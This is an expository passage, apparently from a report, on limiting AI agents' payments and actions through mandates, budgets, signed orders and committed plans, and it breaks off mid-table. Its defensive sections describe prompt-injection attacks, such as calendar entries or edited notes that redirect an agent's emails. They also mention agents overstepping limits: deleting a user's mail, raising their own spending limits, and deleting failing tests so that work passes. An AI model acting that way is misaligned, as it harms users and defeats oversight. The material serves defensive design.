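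Under Article 66 of the compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a payer who has given a payee permission for a payment can't normally revoke it unless the payee and the payment providers agree. Stopping the agent after the purchase would therefore not bring the money back. Article 75 makes the payer's bank liable for executing a payment correctly, and under Article 74, a payment that follows the account identifier on the order counts as having gone to the right payee. For the running shoes, the bank would have met its duty when the shop received €199, whatever the quality of the shoes.

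Under the text, banks also cannot treat an agent's purchase as suspicious solely because it is unusual. The regulation exempts some payments that go through a commercial agent, but only if that agent acts for just the payer or just the payee. A company whose software represents both shoppers and sellers may therefore be unable to use the exemption. This is an inference from a rule about commercial agents in general, and the European Banking Authority has yet to write guidelines on it.

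### Regulation E and borrowed access

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and bank transfers. Regulation E, which implements it, limits a consumer's loss from unauthorized transfers. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the usual limits as $50 if the consumer reports the transfer within two days of discovering it and $500 if she reports it within 60 days. After that, there is no limit. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized.

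The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. It excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized to make them. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, applies this exclusion even when the person exceeds the authority given. If someone lends a friend a debit card for $50 of groceries and the friend spends $500, the cardholder is "fully liable" for the $500. The cardholder keeps the protection if the other person obtained the card through fraud or robbery.

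The rule is settled for people, but how it applies to AI agents is open. The Consumer Bankers Association asks whether authorizing an agent counts as giving it a means of access, and what happens if someone compromises the agent. The definition of "person" in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* covers human beings and organizations. Software is neither, but the company that runs the agent is an organization. A court could therefore read the rule in two ways, both bad for the consumer. If it treats the company as someone she lent her card to, she pays for transfers beyond what she allowed. If it treats the agent as her own tool, she initiated the transfer herself and it was not unauthorized.

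A hijacked agent is harder to classify. An attacker who injects instructions commits fraud but may never obtain the card, because the agent uses it on the attacker's behalf. A consumer could argue that this is close enough to stealing the card, and the bank could reply that the consumer voluntarily gave the agent access.

Using a mandate to prove that the agent broke a $200 limit may not help the consumer, because the official interpretation holds her liable when someone she gave account access to exceeds the authority she granted. A payment token that works only up to $200 at one shop would protect her better, because it can stop the larger payment. It might also support the untested argument that she never gave anyone access to the rest of her account.

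Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50. The limit does not apply if the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder led others to believe, so a mandate might help her more here. A merchant that received a signed $200 ceiling could hardly claim it believed the agent could spend $250. But for the $199 shoes, the same document would show that the agent had actual authority.

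### Card networks' rules on agent purchases

Card networks protect cardholders beyond what federal law requires, with zero liability for unauthorized transactions and additional chargeback rights. They are now adapting these rules to agents. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) report in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* that Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026. According to TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*, a piece in a software vendor's magazine, Visa's April rules make cardholders responsible for an agent's purchases as if they had made them themselves.

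That article uses an example from lawyers at the firm Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller, but the connection leaves the traveller only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket is useless, even though the booking met every limit. Visa's rules also require payment instructions defined by the cardholder and order confirmations kept for 120 days, according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*. In the flight example, those documents would show what the agent bought but not why it chose that connection.

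American Express has gone further in the cardholder's favour. In April it announced protection for mistaken purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits this protection to US credit cards and to agents that use the American Express developer kit. The company must also have received a purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated, which makes an intent record a condition for getting money back. The protection covers "eligible agent errors", so whether the running shoes qualify depends on whether a bad choice within the limits counts as an error.

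Suresh points out that this would compensate the cardholder but would not settle what losses the merchant has to absorb. Existing rules for payment tokens generally make the issuer bear the loss when an agent authenticates properly but fraud still occurs. According to Suresh, no network has yet adopted a special rule that shifts liability for agent purchases from one company to another. The lack of such a rule may soon matter more. Birch reports that Meta's Muse agent gained 10 million US downloads in 40 days, that shopping was its most common use, and that the average purchase was above $200.

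### EMVCo's shared record of intent

The card-standards body EMVCo (2026) released a draft framework on September 1, 2026, for sharing what a consumer has authorized. It proposes Intent Services, through which authorized companies could register a consumer's permission and retrieve or update it before, during and after a purchase. Verifiable Intent and similar formats would still provide the signatures.

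The service is meant for permissions that last beyond one purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. If the first three orders come to $240, a fourth for $70 exceeds the limit, although the card is valid and the fourth shop has done nothing wrong. A shared record of earlier spending would reveal the overspending.

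Such a record could also make disputes easier to resolve. An issuer could look up what the consumer had allowed and whether the permission was still active at the time of the purchase, without waiting for the merchant to find its copy. That would help in disputes over a cancelled permission or an exhausted budget. It would help little in the dispute over the running shoes, because the shared record would contain the same list of forty models.

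EMVCo accepted comments on the draft until September 30, and adoption is voluntary. Later work may add ways to identify the agent and to flag a payment as an agent's purchase. The framework covers only cards. The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to choose cheaper payment systems, including ones based on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value). Those systems may lack the card networks' chargeback rights, and it is unclear how far Regulation E covers cryptocurrency payments.

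## Signed orders on blockchains: fixing the outcome and leaving the route open

Blockchain payments are normally final, so users cannot rely on chargebacks and need limits that apply before the money moves. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. It can store programs, called smart contracts, which hold digital tokens and release them only when their code allows. Every computer on the network runs the same code and gets the same result, so a smart contract can act as a checker that the user's agent does not control.

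An ordinary blockchain transaction specifies the steps to carry out. For example, someone who wants to exchange USDC, a stablecoin worth about a dollar, for ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, signs an instruction to trade with a particular pool of tokens. An intent, as blockchain developers use the word, instead specifies what result the signer will accept. CoW Protocol's *Intents* describes it as a "signed expression of trading constraints" that nobody can execute directly. Third parties called solvers compete to find a way to produce the result, and the winner submits the transaction.

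Signed orders differ from ordinary trades partly in degree, because an ordinary trade usually has a minimum too and fails if the price slips too far. But an ordinary trade's route is fixed and often public before it runs, so other traders can trade ahead of it and push the price down towards that minimum. The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes signed orders as partly a response to this problem.

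### An order with a falling price

Suppose a user signs an order to sell 1,000 USDC for at least 0.25 ETH within 60 seconds. The amount a solver must deliver starts at 0.26 ETH and falls steadily to the minimum. After *t* seconds it is:

```
a(t) = 0.26 - 0.01 × t/60
```

At 30 seconds, a solver must deliver 0.255 ETH. Suppose solver A can obtain 0.2562 ETH for the 1,000 USDC after its costs, and solver B can obtain 0.255. A could fill the order at a profit after about 23 seconds. It would earn more by waiting, but B could take the order from 30 seconds onwards, so A has to act before then. The user receives slightly more than 0.255 ETH, an amount set by the second-best solver. Without B, A could wait until the last second, deliver only the 0.25 ETH minimum that the signature guarantees, and keep about $20 more.

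UniswapX, a system from the company behind the Uniswap exchange, settles orders of this kind. Uniswap's *Architecture* lists what its contract does when a solver submits one:

1. It validates the order.
2. It works out the amounts due, such as 0.255 ETH at 30 seconds.
3. It moves the user's 1,000 USDC to the solver's contract. The user's signature covers the whole order as well as this transfer.
4. It runs the solver's contract, which can obtain the ETH in any way it likes.
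5. It verifies that the user's address has received the ETH.

All five steps belong to one transaction, which either completes or has no effect on anyone's tokens. If the money is handed over in step 3 and the solver then delivers too little, the user still has the USDC. The contract therefore doesn't need to check the solver's route, and the ETH can come from one pool, from ten, or from the solver's own stock.

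The exchange contract measures a trade's effect after it happens and undoes the trade if the result falls short of the signed order. This removes a weak point in Zhu and Wang's theorem, which depends on predicting a call's effect correctly. Few of an agent's other tools can undo an action, such as sending an email, after checking its effect.

If no solver fills the order in time, it expires. The user keeps the USDC and pays Uniswap nothing for the failed attempt, but has lost a minute, in which the price may have moved. A minimum set slightly above the market price causes a false refusal, just as a grocery limit of $80 does for an $81 basket.

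### How UniswapX and CoW Protocol choose a solver

Anyone can fill a UniswapX order once it opens to all, but a company that quoted a price for it has often filled it by then. Under rules that Uniswap (2026) extended in June to Base and Arbitrum, two blockchains built on Ethereum, that company sets the order's parameters and gets a short exclusive period to fill it. During that period, a rival has to beat the exclusive price by a set margin. With a margin of 0.25% and an exclusive price of 0.256 ETH, the rival would have to deliver 0.25664 ETH.

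The quoting company therefore influences the terms it will be held to, much as a shopping agent drafts its own mandate. The user's protection is the minimum they sign and the chance that someone else will offer more. Uniswap (2025) reports that 80% of UniswapX swaps have settled at a better price than the user's quote, which is encouraging only if the quotes were competitive.

CoW Protocol groups orders into batches. Solvers have a fixed time to propose how to settle each batch, and the protocol picks the proposal with the greatest surplus, which is the value delivered above the minimums that traders signed. If the user with a 0.25 ETH minimum receives 0.256 ETH, the surplus on that order is 0.006 ETH. A solver can also match a user selling USDC for ETH directly with one doing the reverse. The protocol is named after this "coincidence of wants", although a thesis cited in *Execution Welfare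 Across Solver-based DEXes* (Yuminaga, Chen and Sui, 2025) found these matches to be negligible.

Only solvers on an approved list can settle CoW orders, and they must post a bond. A smart contract verifies the user's signature and the conditions of the trade, but solvers compete off the blockchain. As with UniswapX, the user has strong protection against getting less than the minimum, but weaker protection against missing the best available price.

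*An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (2024) compares the solver to an employee whose interests differ from the employer's. *RediSwap* (2024) argues that UniswapX's solvers have reason to deliver only the limit price, because anyone who meets it can take the order, whereas CoW's solvers have to offer the best solution to win. The argument is strongest when few solvers are competing, because a solver with rivals can lose the order by holding out for the minimum, as solver A would to B in the example.

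### What users received

Yuminaga and colleagues compared actual trades on three solver-based exchanges between August 2023 and February 2024 with what the same trades would have earned in a Uniswap pool, after fees. For each one, they simulated a direct trade using the pool's state just before the block (a group of transactions added to the ledger together) in which the solver filled the order.

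For trades between USDC and ETH, all three exchanges did better than Uniswap's older type of pool, V2. Against the newer V3 pool, the typical result was close to zero or slightly negative, and only CoW consistently gave users more. Large trades gained the most:

| Exchange | Gain over the V3 pool on large USDC–ETH trades | Share of volume held by leading solvers |
|---|---|---|
| CoW | Over 0.2%, sometimes near 1.5% | Largest solver, 25% |
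| 1inch Fusion | About 0.05% to 0.1% | Largest three, 80% |
| UniswapX | About 0% to 0.1% | Largest two, over 90% |

Three exchanges are too few to show whether CoW's less concentrated market explains its results, and the exchanges also differ in where their solvers get tokens. The gains also depended on trade size. UniswapX trades below 5 ETH tended to show almost no gain, or a loss, compared with V3, so the user selling 1,000 USDC might have done as well or better by trading directly.

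The benchmark probably makes the solvers look better than they are, because it uses a single pool and modern trading software can split an order among several. The data also leave out unfilled orders and the cost of waiting. CoW and 1inch were paying solvers in their own tokens at the time, so part of the gain was a subsidy.

*Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges* (Zhang, 2026) examines what happened when CoW changed its solver rewards in December 2025. The new rules tied the maximum reward to the revenue from each winning solution, which favoured large orders. In 395 days of data, the top solver's average share of trading value rose from about 30% before the change to 40% after it. Concentration rose for large orders and fell for small ones. When Zhang removed the largest solver, this pattern held, but most of the overall rise in concentration disappeared.

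Prices apparently did not get worse. A simple comparison with UniswapX suggested that users lost 0.25%, but Zhang rejected it because the two exchanges were already diverging before the change. A second method, which builds an artificial comparison group, gave a difference of about 0.03%, indistinguishable from zero. Zhang concludes that any average change was below about 0.07%, or 70 cents on 1,000 USDC. The two methods disagree, so that bound is less certain, and an average could hide worse prices on the large orders where concentration rose.

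### Proving delivery on another blockchain

The exchange contract can verify delivery because the USDC and the ETH are on the same ledger. Suppose instead that the user has 1,000 USDC on Ethereum and wants it on Arbitrum. The user locks the money in a contract on Ethereum, and a solver pays the user on Arbitrum from its own funds. A contract on one blockchain cannot read the other's ledger. *IntentFuzz* (Augusto, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate settlement system has to compare the payment with the order before it releases the locked money to the solver.

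A single transaction can no longer undo everything. An honest solver bears the risk while it waits for repayment, but if the settlement system accepts a false claim of delivery, the user can lose the deposit and receive nothing. To verify a claim, the system can accept it unless someone challenges it within a set period, or it can require cryptographic proof that the payment took place. *OIF Catalyst Standup*, developers' meeting notes, describes work on both methods.

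Waiting for challenges ties up solvers' money. In *Exploiting Liquidity Exhaustion Attacks in Intent-Based Cross-Chain Bridges*, Augusto, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.5 million orders worth $9.24 billion, placed on Mayan Swift, deBridge and Across between June and November 2025. Solvers typically waited around 20 minutes for repayment on Mayan Swift and deBridge, and about two hours on Across. An attacker can place large orders to use up the solvers' funds, then fill other people's orders at a profit or leave them unfilled.

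The researchers tested this by adding simulated attacks to the historical record. On deBridge, where one solver filled 94% of orders, 80.5% of 210 attacks made money, with an average profit of $286. The Across protocol resisted profit-seeking attackers because its solvers had much more money and thinner margins. An attacker willing to lose money could disrupt all three protocols. Nobody in these attacks received less than they signed for, but a signed minimum doesn't ensure that anyone will fill the order.

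ERC-7683, a proposed Ethereum standard, is meant to attract more solvers by making orders from different services easier to read. Its first draft, from 2024, standardized fields such as the deadline but left the tokens and amounts to each service. *ERC-7683 Redux*, a proposal from developers who include the original authors, says that few services adopted that draft. In the current draft, each service publishes a resolver, a contract that translates its orders into a common list of steps and payments. The resolver also lists any assumptions it can't check, and the solver has to decide whether to accept them. *ERC-7683* says that it does not guarantee the security of the system that settles the order, and each service still has to handle proof of delivery itself.

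Some contracts also fail to make checks they could make on their own. Augusto and colleagues built a program, IntentFuzz, that sends altered orders to copies of live contracts. It found 22 violations across 24 deployments. In thirteen, the contract didn't compare the deadline in the signed order with the current time, so it accepted a deposit for an order that had already expired. In the examples the researchers describe, no solver could fill such an order and the money stayed locked. In the other nine, someone could open the same order twice.

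Checking after the fact is also dangerous when delivery does more than move the solver's money. In a reply to *ERC-7683 Redux*, a developer of the privacy service Shinobi.cash described an attacker who acts as both user and solver. The attacker pays funds into the service under someone else's compliance label. The service accepts them, and the attacker never completes the settlement that would have exposed the mismatch.

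### Permissions that let an agent spend

An order covers one trade, so an agent that trades every week or pays subscriptions needs a standing permission. Giving the agent the wallet's main key would let it control everything in the wallet. Developers instead use session keys, which Eco's *ERC-7715 Session Keys* defines as short-lived keys that can send transactions only within stated limits, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted contracts and an expiry time.

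Ethereum's draft standard *ERC-7715* defines how an application asks a wallet for permission, and a second draft, ERC-7710, defines how contracts check and use that permission. An ERC-7715 request states whether the wallet may narrow the permission before granting it, and can include an expiry time. *EIP-7715 account with permissions*, by the wallet maker TokenPocket, gives the example of an agent that may spend 10 USDT, a stablecoin, each month.

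MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions* describes an arrangement in which the agent can use a separate account that holds no tokens. To pay a 10 USDT subscription, the agent presents the user's signed permission to a contract called a delegation manager. The contract checks the permission and its restrictions, then has the user's account make the payment. If the agent asks for 12 USDT, the transaction fails, whatever instructions the agent has read. The check happens on the blockchain, so the agent can't avoid it by using a different application.

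A spending cap limits what leaves the wallet but not what comes back. An agent allowed to spend 1,000 USDC on an exchange could accept 0.01 ETH for it. Requiring the agent to trade through signed orders that set a minimum return would help, provided the agent doesn't choose the minimum. If the minimum were too low, competing solvers might still offer more, but the user would be relying on them and not on the record.

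### Bybit and the problem of blind signing

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in ETH from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Several people had to approve each transfer from the wallet, and they approved this one through a web interface from a company called Safe, which showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. The attackers had altered the interface's code, and the data the approvers signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. The approvers' hardware devices are supposed to provide an independent check, but they did not show the transaction in a form the approvers could readily understand. Signing data without being able to read it is called blind signing.

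Every signature was valid, and the blockchain carried out what the approvers had signed. AP2 requires a trusted surface to be ordinary code, and Safe's interface was, but that requirement isn't enough if an attacker can change the code. Requiring several approvers didn't help because they all relied on the same false display.

The theft strengthened the case for clear signing, in which a wallet translates the data into plain terms before asking for approval. Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, had already proposed a format for this, ERC-7730, in 2024. A contract's developers publish a file that explains each field, so a device can show the token, amount and recipient instead of a string of code. The device needs to get that file through a channel the attacker doesn't control. If a contract has no file, the safe choice is to refuse the transaction, because showing unreadable data would leave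 the same gap. AP2 likewise requires a checker to refuse when it doesn't recognize a limit.

What people sign also affects how much they can lose when a screen shows them false information. Bybit's approvers signed a transaction that changed who controlled the wallet, which put everything in it at risk. A user deceived into signing a bad exchange order can lose only the tokens the order offers for sale. A wallet that accepted only narrow orders would be safer, though its owners would still need a way to change its rules.

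### Results that no contract can measure

A contract can check a payment of 0.255 ETH because the ledger it runs on is the official record of who owns ETH. The ledger doesn't record whether a pair of running shoes has arrived and fits, so someone would have to report that, and the contract would depend on that person's honesty. Holding the payment until the buyer confirms would protect her, but a dishonest buyer could refuse to confirm.

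Leaving the route open also assumes that the user doesn't care about the route. This is nearly true for a currency exchange, since one ETH is as good as another, but false for much of what people ask agents to do. The record permits every route that leads to an outcome it accepts, so it avoids excess authority only if the user would accept all of those routes. If Summer Yue had signed an order for an inbox with fewer than 100 messages, deleting her email would have fulfilled it. A programmer who asks only for software that passes its tests has likewise permitted an agent to delete the failing tests.

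## Budgets: limiting the total when purchases cannot be listed

Sometimes nobody can list the right purchases in advance or describe a result that software could check. For example, a person who asks an agent to research a market doesn't know which databases will charge for access or how often the agent will need them, but she can still limit the total cost to $1,000. A budget is the weakest kind of intent record because it permits any purchase within the limit, but it is also the most widely usable, since the checker only needs to track total spending.

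Let *S* be the amount already spent, *a* the next payment and *B* the budget. The checker accepts the payment if:

```
S + a ≤ B
```

A budget limits an agent's total spending by adding the amount of each purchase to a running total. A ceiling on each purchase, such as $200 for a pair of sneakers, doesn't limit the total, so an agent could make thirty purchases at $200 and spend $6,000. A $1,000 budget would stop it after the fifth. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets developers set both limits in its payment software. The cumulative limit has to name a currency, because amounts in different tokens can't be added together.

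### A $1,000 budget in AP2

AP2's budget limit caps the total spent under one open payment mandate, and its recurrence limit sets how often and how many times the agent may reuse that mandate. AP2's examples are a budget of $1,000 and a monthly recurrence with at most 12 uses.

Suppose a user signs both a $1,000 budget and a recurrence limit, and the agent buys $90 of office supplies each month. After 11 months it has spent $990. The twelfth purchase would bring the total to $1,080, so the checker refuses it, even though the recurrence limit allows it.

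The budget covers the whole life of the mandate and does not reset each month, so the two limits allow the agent to spend the entire $1,000 in January. If the user adds a $100 ceiling per purchase, a hijacked agent can spend only $100 before the next month, which gives her time to notice.

The specification does not make clear whether its budget example is in dollars or cents, and the same is true of its limit on amounts. It also has no step for subtracting refunds, so goods the user returns still count against her budget.

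### When two checkers share a budget

An open mandate can list several ways to pay. Suppose the user sets a $1,000 budget and allows two cards, held in wallets run by different companies, and the agent signs a $600 purchase for each card. Neither wallet has a record of earlier payments, so each accepts its purchase as within budget, and the agent spends $1,200 in total.

Giving both checkers the same counter does not fully solve this, because both may read it before either updates it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this problem with three agents running at once. Each agent was to make one language model call costing 23 units (a unit was a thousandth of a cent), and their joint budget was 60 units. In the faulty version, each agent read the total spent, made its call and then recorded the cost. All three read a total of zero and went ahead, and together they overspent in all 30 trials.

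One remedy is to use a lock, so that only one agent at a time can use the counter, and to reserve an estimated cost before each call. Another is to divide the budget into separate shares. Neither remedy allowed overspending in any of 30 trials.

| How the agents shared the budget | Budget | Agents allowed to run | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One total, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| One total, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 |
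| Three equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Three equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The safe versions blocked work that the budget could have covered. The estimate was 31 units per call, so the lock let only one agent run, although two calls would have used 46. Shares of 20 units were too small for any call. Similarly, a locked counter would accept one of the $600 purchases, while two shares of $500 would block both. Khan chose settings that removed nearly all randomness, so the trials show that the fault can occur but don't measure how often it occurs in real systems.

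AP2 relies mainly on a rule that the agent may not sign a second closed mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. The shopping agent must enforce this rule itself, so its software has to protect receipts from the language model, which might otherwise forge a rejection. Payment companies may also cancel tokens they have already issued, but they don't have to.

Taken literally, the rule also prevents monthly purchases, because a successful payment in January produces no rejection and the agent could never pay in February. AP2's designers presumably meant the recurrence limit to be an exception. They also don't explain how two wallets would share a total, though EMVCo's proposed record of intent might eventually provide a way.

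### Payments of a fraction of a cent

Budgets matter most when payments are too small and frequent for anyone to approve. The web's designers reserved an error code, 402 "Payment Required", but according to IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a draft standard, nobody ever standardized it for common use. Coinbase introduced a protocol called x402 in May 2025 that uses the code to let software pay for web services:

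1. The agent requests some data.
2. The server answers with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and the balance for the server.
5. The server delivers the data, and the facilitator settles the payment on a blockchain, sometimes after delivery.

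A weather report costs a tenth of a cent in the example in x402's *Payment Schemes*, so a $10 budget would buy 10,000. The seller can charge a fixed price or, under a scheme called "upto", charge for actual use up to a signed maximum. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, put x402's total at about 130 million transactions by May 2026, although monthly volume had fallen since late 2025.

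A limit on these payments has to be enforced outside the agent. The x402 agent from Fireblocks, a company that safeguards digital assets, has no spending cap in its code. It holds no private keys and must ask Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* places the budgets at that step. MetaMask's *Recurring payments* instead uses an on-chain allowance of 10 USDC a week.

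Such limits can still fail in some cases. MPP's *Managing agent spend*, which documents a similar payment protocol, suggests separate keys for separate applications, each with its own budget. This avoids a shared counter, but five keys with budgets of $10 a day each allow $50 a day in total. Base's *Call a paid service* advises developers to cap total spending across all their running programs. Circle, which issues USDC, confirms a change of limit with a code sent by email, so an agent that can read that mailbox might be able to raise its own limit.

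The seller can also lose money when payments are simultaneous. Ling and colleagues sent 50 requests at once to an AI service under an allowance of one cent. The service checked that some allowance remained but did not reserve any of it for each request. It delivered 4.7 cents' worth of text but collected only about a tenth of a cent, because 46 of the 50 payments failed. Khan's unlocked counter has the same fault, but here the blockchain enforced the payer's limit and the seller bore the loss.

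### Runaway agents and token budgets

An agent can also overspend without buying anything, because its developer pays for every token the model reads or writes. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents from public bug reports on 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. In the most expensive incident, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Another user lost $235 in four days when Claude Code kept looping while condensing its conversation history. In a third project, a single call used up to 2 million tokens. Khan searched for overruns, so the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are.

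Many agent frameworks limit the number of steps, which is a poor substitute for a budget because the cost of a step varies. Others track spending but check it only after each call returns. *GateTruth* (2026), a test of AI models on chip design, describes this weakness in its own software, where one long call can exceed the limit before the next check. If the budget is *B* and no call costs more than *m*, one agent can spend up to *B* + *m*, and *k* agents sharing the budget and working at once can spend up to *B* + *km*.

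Khan tested ways to keep a repeatedly retrying task within a two-cent budget. Five common methods, including step limits and checks after each call, each overspent in all 30 runs. Khan's own library, which reserves the highest likely cost before each call, never overspent. In a separate trial with 40 tasks and a five-cent limit, the library served 22 tasks and refused 18. The agent spent 4.04 cents, while finishing every task would have cost an estimated 7.3 cents. Nearly a cent went unspent because the library's default estimates are typically four to six times the real cost. The estimates can also be too low for reasoning models, whose providers charge for hidden tokens that the usual output limit doesn't cover.

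Stopping an agent early can prevent work the user wants, even when the counter is exact. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) gave an open model 136 short programs to repair, with four runs per program. Without a budget, the model fixed the program in 73.5% of runs. A limit of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, reduced this to 53.5%, but it also cut the tokens used per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179.

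Nabi and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the agent its budget. Stating the limit in the prompt without enforcing it did not work. The agent used 9,281 tokens per run on average, about six times the stated amount. With the limit enforced, 57.9% of repairs succeeded when the prompt announced it, against 60.7% when the prompt had an unrelated sentence of similar length instead. The tasks were small and the model was fairly small, and a stronger model might plan better around a budget.

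### Harm that costs nothing

The amount an agent spends is a poor measure of the harm it does. Summer Yue's agent deleted hundreds of emails without making a payment, and an agent with the right access could delete a company's database on a budget of zero. A weather query that costs a tenth of a cent can also send private data to the seller.

A payment can be within budget and still go to a fraudster. A $1,000 budget would not stop a fake shop from taking $900 for a laptop it never sends. Ling and colleagues found that someone who intercepted a $1 authorization under the "upto" scheme could reuse it for as many as 99 more one-cent calls. The budget limited the theft to the dollar the user had authorized, but did not ensure that the dollar was spent on the user's own work.

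Velocity limits, which cap spending over a period, slow such losses. In an example from Circle's *Custom policies*, an agent may spend $100 per transaction, $500 a day, $2,000 a week and $5,000 a month. A thief who controls the agent would need four days to take $2,000 and would then have to wait for the next week. With only the monthly limit, the thief could take $5,000 within minutes. If the daily total resets at midnight, the agent can spend $500 just before and $500 just after. The daily limit would also block a legitimate purchase of a $600 flight.

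The same page warns that Circle's limits don't restrict which contracts an agent calls, and recommends adding a list of permitted ones. It also says that when an agent approves another program to withdraw tokens later, Circle counts the full approved amount immediately. A budget that counted only completed payments would miss approved withdrawals that haven't happened yet.

Refund windows help if the user notices a bad purchase in time and someone can recover the money. A card issuer can sometimes recover it even when the seller refuses a refund. Brickken's *Payments*, documentation for a tool that pays through x402, warns that these payments are non-refundable, so the budget has to prevent the loss in these cases.

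Escrow means setting money aside until certain conditions hold. In one x402 scheme, the buyer deposits money and signs a voucher for each small charge, and the seller later redeems many vouchers together. The deposit is a budget, though money committed to one seller can't be spent with another. Escrow that holds payment until goods arrive would keep the fake laptop shop from getting paid, provided someone trustworthy confirms delivery.

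None of these would have saved Yue's email, but a budget can count actions instead of dollars. A limit of twenty deletions would have stopped her agent after twenty messages, though those could have been the twenty she needed most.

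## Committed plans: fixing the tool calls before reading untrusted data

A budget of twenty deletions lets the agent choose which twenty emails to delete. Summer Yue would have been better protected by a list of the exact messages, which she could have approved before the agent deleted any. A committed plan is a record of this kind, a sequence or program of tool calls that the agent can't change once it starts reading outside data. Engineers who manage servers already work from plans like this.

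### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform, a HashiCorp program, sets up servers, databases and networks from an engineer's description of the system she wants. It compares the description with its record of what already exists and lists the changes it would make, ending with a count such as "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that she can save the list, review it with colleagues, and have Terraform make exactly those changes later, even from a different machine.

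Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, passing the plan file counts as approval, even for deletions, and the engineer can't add planning options at that point. Reviewing the plan before applying it is therefore the engineer's last chance to notice a mistake.

A correct plan can also become wrong before it runs. Suppose the plan deletes an unused server, but a colleague then uses Terraform to put a customer website on it. An answer to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, on HashiCorp's forum, describes how Terraform guards against this. Each version of Terraform's record has an identifier for the series it belongs to and a serial number that rises with every new version. The saved plan contains both, and Terraform refuses to run it unless both match the latest version. The hosted edition automatically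 discards plans that don't match, according to HashiCorp's *modes and options*.

This test checks only Terraform's record, not the servers themselves. If the colleague sets up the website by hand, the record stays the same and the plan passes. The test may also refuse a plan needlessly. For example, kansberry had a plan refused as stale although the contents of the record had not changed.

### When the facts change after the check

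Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks something, then acts on the result after the thing has changed. For example, an agent might confirm that a file contains the final version of a contract, then email the file after someone has replaced it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes research that found the problem in ten open-source browser agents. It occurs there because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

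Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 tasks to study the gap between check and action. They tried rewriting the prompt, monitoring the data for changes, and fusing tools so that the check and the action happen together. Together, the three remedies reduced the vulnerabilities in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%. UniswapX avoids the gap by checking delivery and moving the money in a single transaction, but ordinary file stores and mail services offer no such transaction.

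### Planning before reading

An ordinary agent reads the result of each tool call before choosing the next one, so text injected into a result can change the agent's later actions. Under plan-then-execute, the model plans every step from the user's request before it reads any outside data. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends that software keep the plan unchanged during execution.

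Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss, John Doe. The plan has two steps:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

If a calendar entry contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent doesn't forward it, because the plan has no step that forwards mail. A fixed plan is stricter than per-task permissions, which allow a tool but let the agent decide when and how often to use it. But the text of the email comes from the calendar, so an attacker who can write calendar entries can still decide what John Doe reads.

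Terraform's plans also have blanks, marked "known after apply", for values the cloud provider fills in later, such as the identifier of a server that doesn't exist yet. In an agent's plan, an attacker may be able to fill in the blank, and some blanks matter more than the text of an email. If a user says "send the budget to the address in Monday's notes", anyone who can edit the notes can choose who receives the budget, even if the agent follows its plan exactly.

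### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a committed plan with a check on the values that fill its blanks. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". It builds on a design by Willison that uses two language models:

- The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in Python. It never sees what the tools return.
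- The quarantined model reads untrusted data and extracts what the program needs. It has no tools, so it can only return a value.

Ordinary code, called the interpreter, runs the program. It stores each result in a variable and attaches a label that records where the value came from and who may receive it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects the arguments and their labels. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change the value of a variable but can't give the planning model instructions.

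Suppose the user's request is "Send the budget to Lena. Her address is in Monday's meeting notes." The planning model writes:

```
notes   = read_file("Monday meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Lena's address?", notes)
budget  = read_file("budget")
send_email(to = address, attachment = budget)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes has replaced Lena's address with one that looks similar. When the program reaches its last line, the interpreter holds these values:

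| Variable | Value | Source on the label | Permitted readers on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes | Text of the notes | A shared file | Everyone at the meeting |
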